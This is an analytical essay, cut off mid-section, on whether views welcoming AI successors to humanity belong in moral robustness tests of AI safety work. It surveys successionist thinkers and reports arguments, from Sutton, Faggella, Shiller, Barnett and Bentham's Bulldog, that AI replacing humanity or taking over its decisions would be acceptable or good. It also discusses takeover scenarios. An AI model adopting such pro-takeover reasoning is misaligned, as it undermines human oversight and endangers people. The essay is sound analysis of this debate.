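# Should views that welcome AI successors count when AI safety interventions are tested for moral robustness?

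## What a moral robustness test is

A moral robustness test checks whether an intervention is good on every moral view admitted to the test, or on nearly all of them. An intervention is any action meant to change how things turn out, such as funding a research programme or passing a law. The test is useful to people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because they disagree about ethics. Some of them care most about the enormous number of people who might live in later centuries, while others give priority to preventing suffering or to the rights of people alive today. If a project is good on all these views, they can all fund it or work on it without first settling their disagreement.

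Two interventions matter most for what follows. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. A pause in AI development would stop companies and governments from building AI systems more capable than the existing ones, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Safety research covers more than alignment. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists work on defining a system's purpose, building the system and verifying that it works as specified, and has a separate heading for assessing the risk that humans lose control.

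### Uncertainty about facts and about morals

*Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "moral uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to facts that bear on a moral choice. Someone who is unsure how likely a nuclear war is to cause human extinction is uncertain about a fact, but someone who is unsure whether the wellbeing of future generations matters morally has a moral uncertainty that more data about wars will not resolve. Both examples come from *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

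A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, including a moral claim. Suppose someone has a 49% credence that the members of some animal species matter morally, and can do something that helps one human very slightly but badly harms those animals. The act is fine on the more likely view, that the animals don't matter, but it still looks reckless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show why many philosophers think that less likely moral views should also have some influence on what people do.

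An intervention's sign on a given moral view is positive if the intervention is good on balance and negative if it is bad. The sign doesn't show how good or bad the intervention is, so a slightly useful project and the most important project in the world both have a positive sign. A robustness test needs only the sign on each view, which makes it easier to run than most ways of handling moral uncertainty, since philosophers have no agreed way to compare how much is at stake on a utilitarian view and on a view that absolutely forbids killing.

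The drawback is that a robust choice may be nobody's favourite. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a partial cure is worth 90, a full cure 100 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of zero, and Jill should prescribe A even though she knows that one of the other two would be better. Jill is uncertain about facts, but people who look for robust interventions reason in much the same way about moral uncertainty, and settle for work that is acceptable on every serious view.

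MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, notes that several philosophers have hoped to draw robust practical lessons this way despite widespread moral disagreement. Others, including Brian Weatherson, reject the approach. Weatherson argues that a person who adjusts her conduct to her doubts about basic moral principles shows a "fetishistic" concern for rightness as such, when she should care about the things that actually matter. The usual reply is that it is hard to find out which principles are true, and people must make decisions in the meantime.

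Even someone who sides with Weatherson has a reason to run the test, because it also helps people with firm and opposed convictions work together. Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, makes this case to longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of present actions on the far future. Baumann was worried about infighting between those who want a flourishing future and those who want above all to prevent vast suffering, and so listed priorities that almost all of them could accept. These include avoiding wars between great powers, preventing a permanent totalitarian regime, and working on the safety and governance of advanced AI, which is a prime example of the caution that longtermists want towards powerful technologies.

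### Extinction, disempowerment and the loss of future value

Much AI safety work aims to prevent a catastrophe, a word people use for several outcomes. Human extinction is the death of the last human. Permanent human disempowerment leaves people alive but unable ever to regain control over their future. The loss of all future value means nothing good happens from then on, to anyone or anything.

These outcomes don't always occur together. An uncontrolled takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity without human consent, would disempower humans but might leave them alive and perhaps even comfortable. If the AI systems killed everyone and then built a civilisation of happy digital minds, a great deal of value would remain on some moral views. A permanent worldwide human dictatorship might destroy most of the value of the future even though humans stayed numerous and some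 of them stayed in charge. The common term "existential risk" covers more than extinction. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* explains it as the risk that humanity's potential is curtailed so drastically that the future is about as bad as extinction would make it.

The distinctions matter more than they used to. Hutchinson (2026) writes in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that longtermists now focus more on AI risks that fall short of extinction. She suggests this may be because alignment looks more promising than it did, AI is advancing fast and people worry about how the United States is governed, but she also allows that the shift may be partly social.

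Defining extinction quickly raises ethical questions, as happened during *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), an event on the Effective Altruism Forum from 17 to 23 March. Participants voted on whether extra effort does more good by making "our" extinction less likely or by improving the futures in which "we" survive. A footnote in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) explained that "our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth. One participant, William Kiely, objected that on that definition AI could take over and wipe out every biological human without causing "extinction", so long as the AI carried on. Tremlett considered counting a world of morally valuable digital minds as survival, and a world in which an AI without consciousness outlived humanity as extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that this put a judgement about what is morally valuable into the question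 itself, and that people might never agree on the judgement. His objection is a good one, because deciding whether the future has lost its value requires a moral view, while checking whether humans still exist does not.

In the same discussion, Tremlett defended work against extinction with an argument close to a robustness test. Tremlett argued that visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today, so it is safer to ensure there is a future than to shape it. Reducing extinction risk, Tremlett wrote, is "not recommended on every moral framework" but is recommended on most, and no other idea for shaping the future seemed to have such wide support. The thread included exceptions. One participant expected the far future to be bad on average, so that helping humanity reach it would only multiply the harm. Another placed no moral value on possible lives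 that never begin.

### Suffering-focused views and the two kinds of extinction risk

Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, works out in detail what follows for people whose main concern is to make bad things less likely. Such people may still value happiness. Gloor roughly estimates that a view is downside-focused if it gives preventing extreme suffering something like 100 or 1,000 times as much weight as creating the best possible happiness.

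So far as anyone knows, suffering exists on only one planet. A civilisation that settled other star systems could create far more of it, in both digital and biological minds. Gloor imagines that 10% of possible futures continue for ever much as the world is today, and that another 10% contain suffering on a cosmic scale. Turning all the ordinary futures into paradises would prevent less suffering than making the terrible ones one percentage point less likely. Someone with a suffering-focused view should therefore judge any intervention by how it changes the chance of the very worst futures.

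Extinction rules most of those futures out, because a dead species does not settle space. Preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war from ending humanity therefore has a cost on this view, though a smaller one than it first seems. Gloor thinks that such a catastrophe would probably only delay the settlement of space, with survivors rebuilding, and estimates that preventing all of them would make settlement 10 to 20% more likely. There is a benefit on the other side, since a world that avoids a collapse may be more stable and have better values than one that has to recover from it. Gloor's tentative conclusion, offered without much confidence, is that the benefit does not fully make up for the cost. Work against these extinction risks comes out as unpromising for suffering-focused people and possibly harmful. (Gloor adds that they should not try to raise extinction risk either, and should look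 for more cooperative ways to reduce future suffering.)

The calculation reverses for AI because a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would advance technology, whereas a nuclear war sets it back. The AI might well spread through space to pursue its goals, and it could create huge numbers of suffering minds, for instance as components of its own machinery or in simulations run for research. It would have no reason to spare them. Making AI share a concern for suffering would prevent much of this. On the same moral view, stopping a deadly pandemic can therefore have negative value and alignment research positive value, although both lower the chance of human extinction.

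The positive sign is uncertain because alignment research that nearly succeeds may produce something worse than an AI with random goals, such as a system that tries to create as many happy minds as possible but is mistaken about what happiness is. Gloor rates alignment work as roughly neutral or slightly positive when researchers pay little attention to such near misses, and as strongly positive when they guard against them. So the sign depends on how people do the work and on disputed guesses about the future, as well as on the moral view.

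### Four views and one intervention

To illustrate the test, suppose that a programme of alignment research lowers the chance that AI systems kill and replace humanity from 10% to 9%, and has no other effect. About eight billion people are alive. The first three rows of the table show familiar moral views. The fourth shows a pro-successor view, which holds that the replacement of humanity by AI would be acceptable or good in at least some circumstances. Some AI researchers and technologists hold such views. The table uses the any-successor view, which welcomes any AI that is more capable than humans, whatever its character.

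| Moral view | What the research does, on that view | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian: the more wellbeing in the world, the better | Makes a long future full of good human lives more likely | Positive |
| Rights-based: nobody may kill people who have not consented | Makes a mass killing less likely | Positive |
| Concerned only with people now alive | Prevents 80 million deaths in expectation | Positive |
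| Any-successor: more capable AI should take humanity's place | Makes the hoped-for replacement less likely | Negative |

Alignment research passes the test with three views on the list but fails when the fourth is added, even though it lowers the risk by the same one percentage point. The plus in the top row also depends on the assumption that a future with humans in it would contain more wellbeing than the one the AI systems would build. A total utilitarian who rejected that assumption would have to change the sign.

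If an intervention must get a plus from every view to pass, adding views can only make passing harder. For any act, one can describe a view that condemns it, so no intervention would pass if the list included every conceivable view. Requiring a plus from nearly all views helps somewhat, but the result then depends on how the views are counted. For example, splitting total utilitarianism into two versions that both favour the research raises support for the research from three views in four to four in five.

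A usable test therefore needs an admission rule for choosing which moral views to consult. People who look for common ground already use such rules, mostly without stating them. Baumann was writing for longtermists within effective altruism. Gloor wanted to take account of plausible moral views and, for the sake of cooperation, of value systems that many people or potential allies endorse. The choice of views can change the answer for AI safety. *Balancing safety and waste*, another post from the effective altruism community, makes this point with less exotic views. It argues that AI safety looks like a clear priority if moral uncertainty pushes people towards common-sense morality, but that the case for an endless pause gets weaker if it pushes them towards views on which AI systems themselves matter morally. Whether alignment research counts as robustly good may depend more on which views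 are consulted than on the research itself, which raises the question of who chooses them.

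## Who welcomes AI successors, and what they disagree about

The any-successor view in the table above is simpler than what most people in this camp say. They usually attach conditions, and some don't make clear whether they hope for AI successors or only expect them. A few of the most famous statements are known only from other people's recollections.

### From Moravec to Faggella

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known early version of the idea in *Mind Children* (1988). He thought of intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected them to outgrow their parents. On this view, the end of biological humanity is more like the passing of a generation than a disaster. Moravec also imagined a robot surgeon gradually moving a human mind into a machine, so some of these successors would once have been people. *Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of opinions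 on the online forum LessWrong, groups him with writers who see humanity evolving onto a different physical basis, including the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues from impartial ethics.

Most of the evidence for the views of Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, comes from a quarrel with Elon Musk at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a press account in which Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page's side of the quarrel in *Life 3.0*. Page argued that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution", according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Calling the step "desirable" is a value judgment as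 well as a forecast. But Page doesn't explain in either account what should happen to the people who are alive when the next step comes, or whether every kind of digital life would be acceptable.

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them for good results, and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In a 2015 talk he asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life, and in a 2023 talk he said that people should not resist succession. More recently, David A. Price interviewed him for a Wall Street Journal article about "cheerful apocalyptics". According to Landymore's summary of the interview, Sutton compared making an AI to having a child, and asked whether parents would want a button to turn the child off if it did the wrong thing. He said that he saw nothing sacred about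 humanity, that most species die out, and that he would accept that outcome if humans really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could".

That last remark rests on a large assumption, and Sutton did not say how anyone could test it. The comparison with children is also a better argument for giving up control than for extinction, because parents expect their grown children to make their own decisions but don't normally expect the children to kill them.

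Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and AI market researcher, has done the most to turn the idea into a movement. He wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so valuable that humanity would be right to let it take over. He held an event on the subject in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025 and an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the symposium, where Faggella asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and of humanity as the torch that carries it for now. He suggested that people should let AI carry the flame if it could take it further and have experiences that no human could imagine.

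The guests did not all agree with him or with each other. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Some guests were transhumanists, who want technology to transform the human species and keep some version of it going. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, and accepted that only a select group would survive. A researcher at one of the large AI companies was content for humans not to survive at all. He reasoned that AI systems learn from human writing, so something of the human spirit would live on in them.

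*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a 2026 paper on what it means for humans to be in control, cites Faggella as one of the successionists who explicitly oppose tormenting and destroying people. It adds that his position still leaves room for digital species to replace humanity as we know it. Both points matter for a robustness test because Faggella may regard a particular AI takeover as a catastrophe and some other end to human rule as a triumph.

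### Thiel's hesitation and Musk's bootloader

The investor Peter Thiel said in a June 2025 interview that the human race should survive, but he often appears in lists of people who want humanity to end because of the same interview. Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh", and then that he didn't know, and Douthat remarked on how long he was hesitating. Clips of the exchange tend to stop there. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) includes what followed. Thiel said that the question had many others implicit in it, and when Douthat asked again whether the human race should survive, he answered "Yes".

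He then explained that he wanted technology to change people's hearts, minds and whole bodies, and to make them immortal. Asked about uploading (copying a mind into a computer), he said he would rather have his body. Torres, a philosopher and severe critic of Silicon Valley, finds this radical enough to compare with eugenics, but does not think Thiel wants separately built AI systems to replace humanity. On this record, Thiel hopes for a drastically altered humanity, so counting his pause as support for AI successors would misclassify him.

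Musk's position is harder to make out. On 3 August 2014, a year before the quarrel with Page, he tweeted that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (quoted in Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, Arena Magazine). A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system. On 5 October 2026, in a post on X, he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (quoted in Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*).

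Readers interpreted this differently. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thought Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI understood Musk to mean that humanity was building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder interpretation, in which Musk had recast his old warning as a form of success but still worried about AI safety.

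The wording fits more than one of these readings. Musk did not write that people should disappear once the superintelligence is on its way, and a real boot loader stays on the computer after the operating system has started. But he had once hoped that humanity did not have this role, and he now described it as a success.

In an interview broadcast on 20 October, Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could not expect to keep control of AI vastly more intelligent than they are, according to an edited Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). He expected such AI to treat humans much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling over them. He also said that AI might still threaten human survival, and that developers should make it curious and truthful so that it would find human civilisation worth keeping. In these remarks, Musk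 predicted that humans would lose control and hoped that they would survive, but he did not clearly say that AI ought to replace them.

### What "successionism" covers

The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the word "successionism" for want of a better one. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he used it for people who expect AI to lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and who accept this. Others have since used it more loosely. Vox applies it to people who think AI should have the world as humanity's rightful heir, even if humans go extinct as a result. So someone who wants AI to govern, and merely tolerates some risk to human survival, may be a successionist in Vox's sense but not in Critch's.

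A distinction from 2026 separates two kinds of successionism. Control successionism is the view that humans should no longer steer the future. Experiential successionism is the view that a universe could be good, or even better than a human one, if AI systems were the only beings in it who experienced anything. A person can hold either view without the other. For example, someone might want wise AI systems to govern a world full of happy humans. Someone else might think that AI minds could matter just as much as human ones and still want humans to stay in charge, perhaps because nobody yet knows which AI systems are conscious.

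Experiential successionists can also be horrified by human extinction. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post associated with the economic researcher Matthew Barnett, argues that impartial utilitarians have no inherent reason to prefer a human future, but also calls extinction a terrible outcome for the people alive when it happens.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term covers too little. Successors could be newly built AI systems with no ancestral connection to humans, or they could be transformed humans, such as people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. Torres reserves "AI successionism" for the view of those who want newly built AI, and points out that many people in Silicon Valley reject this view while hoping to become posthuman themselves. One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, the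 head of OpenAI, who has argued that people will survive the arrival of superintelligence only by merging with machines.

People who welcome AI successors also disagree about what should happen to ordinary humans. On the coexistence view, ordinary humans live on alongside posthumans or AI systems, while on the replacement view the new beings take humanity's place. Torres thinks that in practice coexistence would soon lead to replacement, because ordinary humans would be useless to the new rulers and would use up land, energy and other resources that the rulers wanted.

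Torres may be right about that, but it is a prediction about what powerful beings would do, and people who favour coexistence can reject it. Even if they are naive about the danger, they can still regard human extinction as a disaster, so a robustness test should record them as opposed to replacement. Torres sometimes moves too quickly from this prediction to a claim about people's motives, as with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity overcome its physical limits and that they carry risks, which is quite different from saying that biological humans should die out.

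If every person freely chose to become digital over several centuries, *Homo sapiens* would be biologically extinct although nobody had died. A reader's comment under *Unpicking Extinction* argues that people already change their bodies with transplants and hormones, and that a gradual change of this sort would not be bad in any particular way. The same reader would not regard anyone who would commit murder as a worthy successor, even an enhanced human. The views that matter most for AI safety concern newly built AI rather than transformed humans.

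### Four kinds of view

The any-successor view, which sets no conditions on the AI's character, comes closest to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc in 2022, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", Vox reports. *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes a website promoting the movement that disclaims any affinity even for "the human mind structure".

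Even this position depends on a prediction about consciousness. A highly capable AI might have no experiences, in which case a universe under its control would contain nobody for whom anything could be good. *Unpicking Extinction* quotes the e/acc answer that such "zombie" intelligence would lose out in competition with conscious intelligence. If that is true, every AI able to displace humanity would have at least one of the qualities that Faggella cares about. He and an e/acc supporter might then want much the same future and disagree only about whether it will come without special effort. If the prediction is false, some e/acc supporters might turn out not to hold the any-successor view.

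The worthy-successor view welcomes replacement only by AI with certain valuable qualities. Its supporters disagree about which qualities count and how many are necessary. Alexander, an essayist who writes about AI risk, would be more comfortable with successors that were conscious, were distinct individuals rather than parts of one mind, and cared about art, science and philosophy. He describes two futures to show how much these qualities matter. In one, AI systems and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics and put up monuments to great robots of the past, while humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. In the other, an AI with no consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander expects something in between by default, and thinks people would have to work hard to get successors they could be proud of.

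The voluntary-replacement view favours replacement only if nobody kills or coerces any living person. Alexander is sympathetic to this view as well. He imagines an alien fleet coming to wipe out humanity and take its resources. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than humans, with hopes and dreams of their own, but he thinks even Page would want the humans to win. He concludes that the rights to life, liberty and property outweigh the invaders' superior qualities, and that he would be most willing to accept AI successors if they did not take over by force.

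People can disagree about what counts as force. In the simplest peaceful case, people have fewer children and regard AI systems as their heirs, until no humans are left. But Critch describes a gradual route to extinction in which companies automate one industry after another, until machines can run the economy without people. Critch put the chance of this at about 50%, in addition to a 35% chance that humans lose control of one of the first highly capable systems. A small fraction of people go along with this gradual process willingly, but the rest never agreed to it, and pollution or a shortage of resources would kill them too. Someone with a voluntary-replacement view should reject that future, even though it involves no violent attack.

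The handover view is that AI should take over steering the future, whether or not humans live on. It belongs with the other three views because it would end human rule, but it doesn't require anyone to die. Its most developed defence is by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog.

The table places each speaker as well as the record allows.

| Person | Nearest kind of view | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
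| Moravec | Worthy-successor | Whether machines that inherited nothing from human culture would count as offspring |
| Page | Any-successor or worthy-successor | What qualities digital life must have, and what should happen to living people |
| Sutton | Any-successor or worthy-successor | What would make one universe better than another |
| Faggella | Worthy-successor | How anyone would recognise an AI that qualified |
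| Verdon | Any-successor | Whether he would still hold it if advanced AI were not conscious |
| Alexander | Voluntary-replacement, with worthy-successor conditions | How much weight each condition has |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Handover | How long humans would keep a share of the future |
| Musk | None with confidence | Whether he welcomes the loss of human control or only expects it |
| Thiel | None; he wants transformed humans | How much of present human nature he would keep |

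### The case for handing over decisions

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that these systems should have values that change as they think about ethics. Forethought, the research group that published *Against Maxipok*, ran the piece in its newsletter in June 2026. It is a personal guest post by a visiting scholar, so it does not state the group's position.

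The argument starts with the claim that AI could in principle be far more compassionate and honest than any person, because developers can aim for goodness when they build it, while evolution did not design humans to be good. AI could also be much more intelligent and act fast enough for a period of very rapid technological change. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI systems are already nicer and more reflective than people.

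The rest of the argument is about how bad a moral mistake would be. Philosophers disagree about whether adding more happy people to the world always makes it better, or only if their lives are good enough to pass some threshold. If there is no threshold, the best future might contain an enormous number of people whose lives are only just worth living, but that future could be worse than nothing if there is one. A civilisation that settled the question wrongly and then spread through space might therefore lose almost everything of value.

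Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures. In the best, AI systems find the correct moral values and act on them. In the second, they work out a compromise that does well on all reasonable moral views. If reflection would lead half of humanity to one theory, 30% to another and 20% to a third, the AI might decide as a parliament with seats in those proportions would. In the third, nobody guides the future by any particular moral view, which is what Bentham's Bulldog expects if humans stay in charge. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise has less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that the unguided future has less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. On these guesses, continued human control would achieve less than 1% of the possible value.

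These figures are guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. It also depends on a pessimistic view of how people respond to moral advice. Humans could in principle keep control and ask wise AI systems what to do, which would capture much of the benefit. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that humans would listen. They would probably refuse, for example, if they learned that they ought to fill the universe with lives barely worth living. Bentham's Bulldog counts this as a reason to hand over control, but many people would take it as a reason to keep a veto. The advantage of handover over good advice comes largely from cases in which the AI would do something that humans still did not want after hearing the arguments.

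The proposal sets conditions for handing most decisions to AI systems. People should first have strong evidence that the systems are not secretly pursuing other goals. The systems should be good at philosophy and willing to revise their values in response to new arguments, but their preferences should be stable enough to rely on. They should also be vastly more intelligent than humans and have already done well in less important roles, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the change could happen gradually and within liberal politics. If digital minds had political rights and came to outnumber humans, they would eventually make nearly all the decisions, much as each new generation does.

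Humans might keep nearby resources and govern their own region, while AI systems use distant parts of space to create as much value as possible. Under this plan, humanity would survive and might live very well, but it would have given up control over most of the future, probably for good. Unlike in an uncontrolled takeover, people, or at least their institutions, would have agreed to this.

Similar ideas appear elsewhere in AI safety. According to Torres, *AI 2040*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and other researchers, ends with people willingly giving power to AI systems that have earned their trust. Alexander has gone further than he did in 2024. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes a recent essay in which he would let a godlike and fully aligned AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo asks how people could ever establish that an AI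 was so benevolent, and at what point most of humanity gets to agree. She also met an employee of a large AI company who did not want permanent disempowerment but saw no alternative once superintelligence exists. That employee does not hold the handover view, because they expect a handover but do not favour one.

### How many people hold these views

People arguing about AI online sometimes say that 5 to 10% of AI developers would accept humanity's replacement. The figure probably comes from Critch, whose published range is wider. He thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and possibly as many as 10%, "feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals". He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

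Critch's estimate is an informed impression, since he did not choose the people at random or ask them all the same question. His range is also wide. If he had spoken to 300 people, it would mean anywhere from 3 to 30 of them. The estimate may be too high if people with unusual opinions about extinction are especially keen to discuss them with someone who works on the subject. It may be too low if others keep quiet because they know how their opinion sounds. Faggella's symposium admitted the reporter from Vox only on condition that she named nobody except the keynote speakers.

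Most existing surveys don't measure whether people would welcome AI successors. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. They were estimating how likely this outcome was, and someone who gave a high probability could fear it or welcome it.

The same problem affects polls of the public. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports on a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 American adults. About 69% were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans, including 21% who were extremely concerned, while 25% were not concerned at all. Many of that 25% may simply think that AI will never dominate anyone, so their answers don't show that they would welcome AI successors. Neither researchers nor the public seem to have been polled on whether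 it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Torres's claim that approximately all of the 8.3 billion people on Earth oppose an AI takeover is rhetorical, though a large majority probably would oppose one.

People who have mixed with AI researchers mostly describe successionists as a small minority. Teslo says successionism does not seem popular or common in San Francisco, although she has overheard people say that humans could all disappear so long as something better took their place. She finds the handover view much more widespread. Vox says successionism is not fringe, noting that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, along with people from think tanks that influence American policy. But people can attend a symposium without accepting its theme, as Carson did.

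Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who knows the industry well, agrees that few people think humanity should get out of AI's way, but adds in the interview Landymore reports that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". On another occasion, Lanier said that he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity, and that some of them don't want a "bio baby" because it might attach them to the biological world. Both remarks can be true if the view is rare overall but more common among the people Lanier meets.

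How much a view's popularity matters depends on why someone is running a robustness test. A funder who wants projects that colleagues and AI companies will support has reason to care about a small group with influential jobs, and less reason to care about a view that nobody in those circles holds. For someone unsure which moral view is correct, a view's popularity is weak evidence at best, and the reasons behind it matter more.

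## The argument that impartial ethics favours better successors

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Bioethics, 2017) makes the most carefully argued case for replacing humanity. It argues that if people become able to design artificial creatures who have much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should bring about its own extinction so that its resources can go to creating and sustaining them. Shiller calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis. His argument relies on fairly ordinary ideas about wellbeing and what people owe to later generations, not on ideas about cosmic evolution.

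### Shiller's premises

Shiller assumes that people will be able to give an artificial mind any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, such as consciousness, emotion, creativity and the ability to form relationships. He admits that consciousness is the most controversial of these, and argues for it only briefly, in a footnote. He says that neurons control what people do and engineers are getting better at copying the functions of neurons, so they should eventually be able to build a creature that behaves like a person. If similar processes produced its behaviour, people would have much the same reason to attribute experiences to it as to other animals.

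He also assumes that designers could leave out many human faults. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made anyone happy. As a result, people age, fall ill and die. They want things they can't have, act against their own interests and are cruel to outsiders. Someone designing a mind from scratch would not need to copy any of this.

The moral premise is Shiller's Future Beneficence Principle: if people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, they should, even if this changes who comes to exist. The last clause addresses a well-known puzzle, which arises because a large policy affects who meets whom, and so who is born. Suppose a country wrecks its climate for a small economic gain, and a woman born there in 2150 has a hard life that is still worth living. She can't complain that the policy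 made her worse off, since without it she would never have existed. Most people still think the policy was wrong. Shiller takes this as evidence that it is wrong to harm future generations for a small benefit, whoever they turn out to be.

Shiller then argues that anyone who accepts a duty not to harm future generations should also accept a duty to benefit them. A choice that determines who will exist brings about either a better-off population or a different, worse-off one, so it does not raise or lower any particular person's wellbeing. In such cases, a duty not to harm can only mean a duty not to choose the worse-off population, which amounts to a duty to choose the better-off one. He also points out that most large policies do some good and some harm in the distant future. If the harm counted morally and the good did not, people could adopt hardly any of them.

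The remaining premise is that resources are finite. The land, energy, materials and effort that keep humans alive could instead support artificial creatures with better lives, so people would have to choose between the two. Shiller compares this to parents selecting which of several possible children to have. The philosopher Julian Savulescu thinks parents should select the child who can expect the best life, and Shiller sees no reason why it should matter if that child is made of silicon.

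Shiller's conclusion is milder than the word "extinction" suggests, because he holds a voluntary-replacement view. He says that his argument does not justify forcing replacement on people, and that nobody would have to commit suicide. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each human generation could be much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have each other and their artificial descendants for company, and anyone who wanted a natural child could still have one. Shiller leaves open whether humanity would do anything wrong by refusing, and says only that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" to do. Like Faggella, he also sets conditions on the successors.

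The argument does not support the any-successor view. Shiller expects the successors to be kind and happy because their designers would choose to make them so. If designers could not control what sort of mind they were building, he would have no grounds to expect this.

### Barnett and the asteroid

Matthew Barnett, an economic researcher, criticises the usual longtermist argument for slowing AI down, though he does not propose that humanity should die out. The argument comes from *Astronomical Waste*, an essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that a civilisation spread across space could support more than 10²³ human lives. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would be worth 10¹⁴ lives in expectation, far more than the few billion that faster technological progress could save.

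Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, replies that the longtermist argument works for an asteroid but not for AI. A large enough asteroid would kill everyone and might prevent complex life from ever evolving again, so nobody would settle the stars. AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive. They could build their own civilisation and spread through space, so the enormous number of future lives might still come about, though not as human lives. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement".

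He still regards it as "an absolute disaster" for the eight billion people now alive. But he thinks if the loss is eight billion lives, people should weigh it against the lives AI could save through better medicine. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he expects nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

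Barnett suspects that many longtermists treat the two kinds of extinction alike because they care about the human species as such. He distinguishes this from caring about individual people, who will all die of old age unless medicine improves, and from caring impartially about wellbeing, which would include the wellbeing of AI systems. He compares concern for the species to a nationalist's concern for the nation's survival above the welfare of its people. Every generation dies and leaves the world to others, whose values may be quite different, and Barnett asks why it should be so much worse if those others are AI systems.

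To separate concern for people alive now from concern for the survival of the species, Barnett imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone now alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two years of misery and a painful death, after which a completely separate group of biological humans takes over. The human species survives only in the second future, but Barnett expects that most people would choose the first. He is probably right, but the example shows only that people care more about a century of happiness than about the survival of the species, which may still matter to them a good deal.

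Barnett's suspicion about motives is also less convincing than his point about the asteroid. He accepts that a utilitarian could consistently support delay, for example by arguing that AI systems won't be conscious or will cause immense suffering, but he complains that people rarely make this case in detail. When he raised this complaint with other effective altruists, some answered at once that AI systems would probably not value the things that make a future good. Someone with no special attachment to the human species could make that prediction.

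The contrast with the asteroid does not hold for every AI catastrophe. In a comment on *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Tremlett pointed out that someone might misuse AI to make a biological weapon that killed everybody before AI systems could look after themselves. The power stations would then fail and the AI systems would stop too, leaving no successors, just as an asteroid would.

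### Whether the successors would feel anything

The most common objection to both arguments, which e/acc also faces, is that AI systems may have no experiences, in which case nothing could be good for them. Bostrom has used the phrase "a Disneyland without children" to describe a future with advanced technology but no consciousness.

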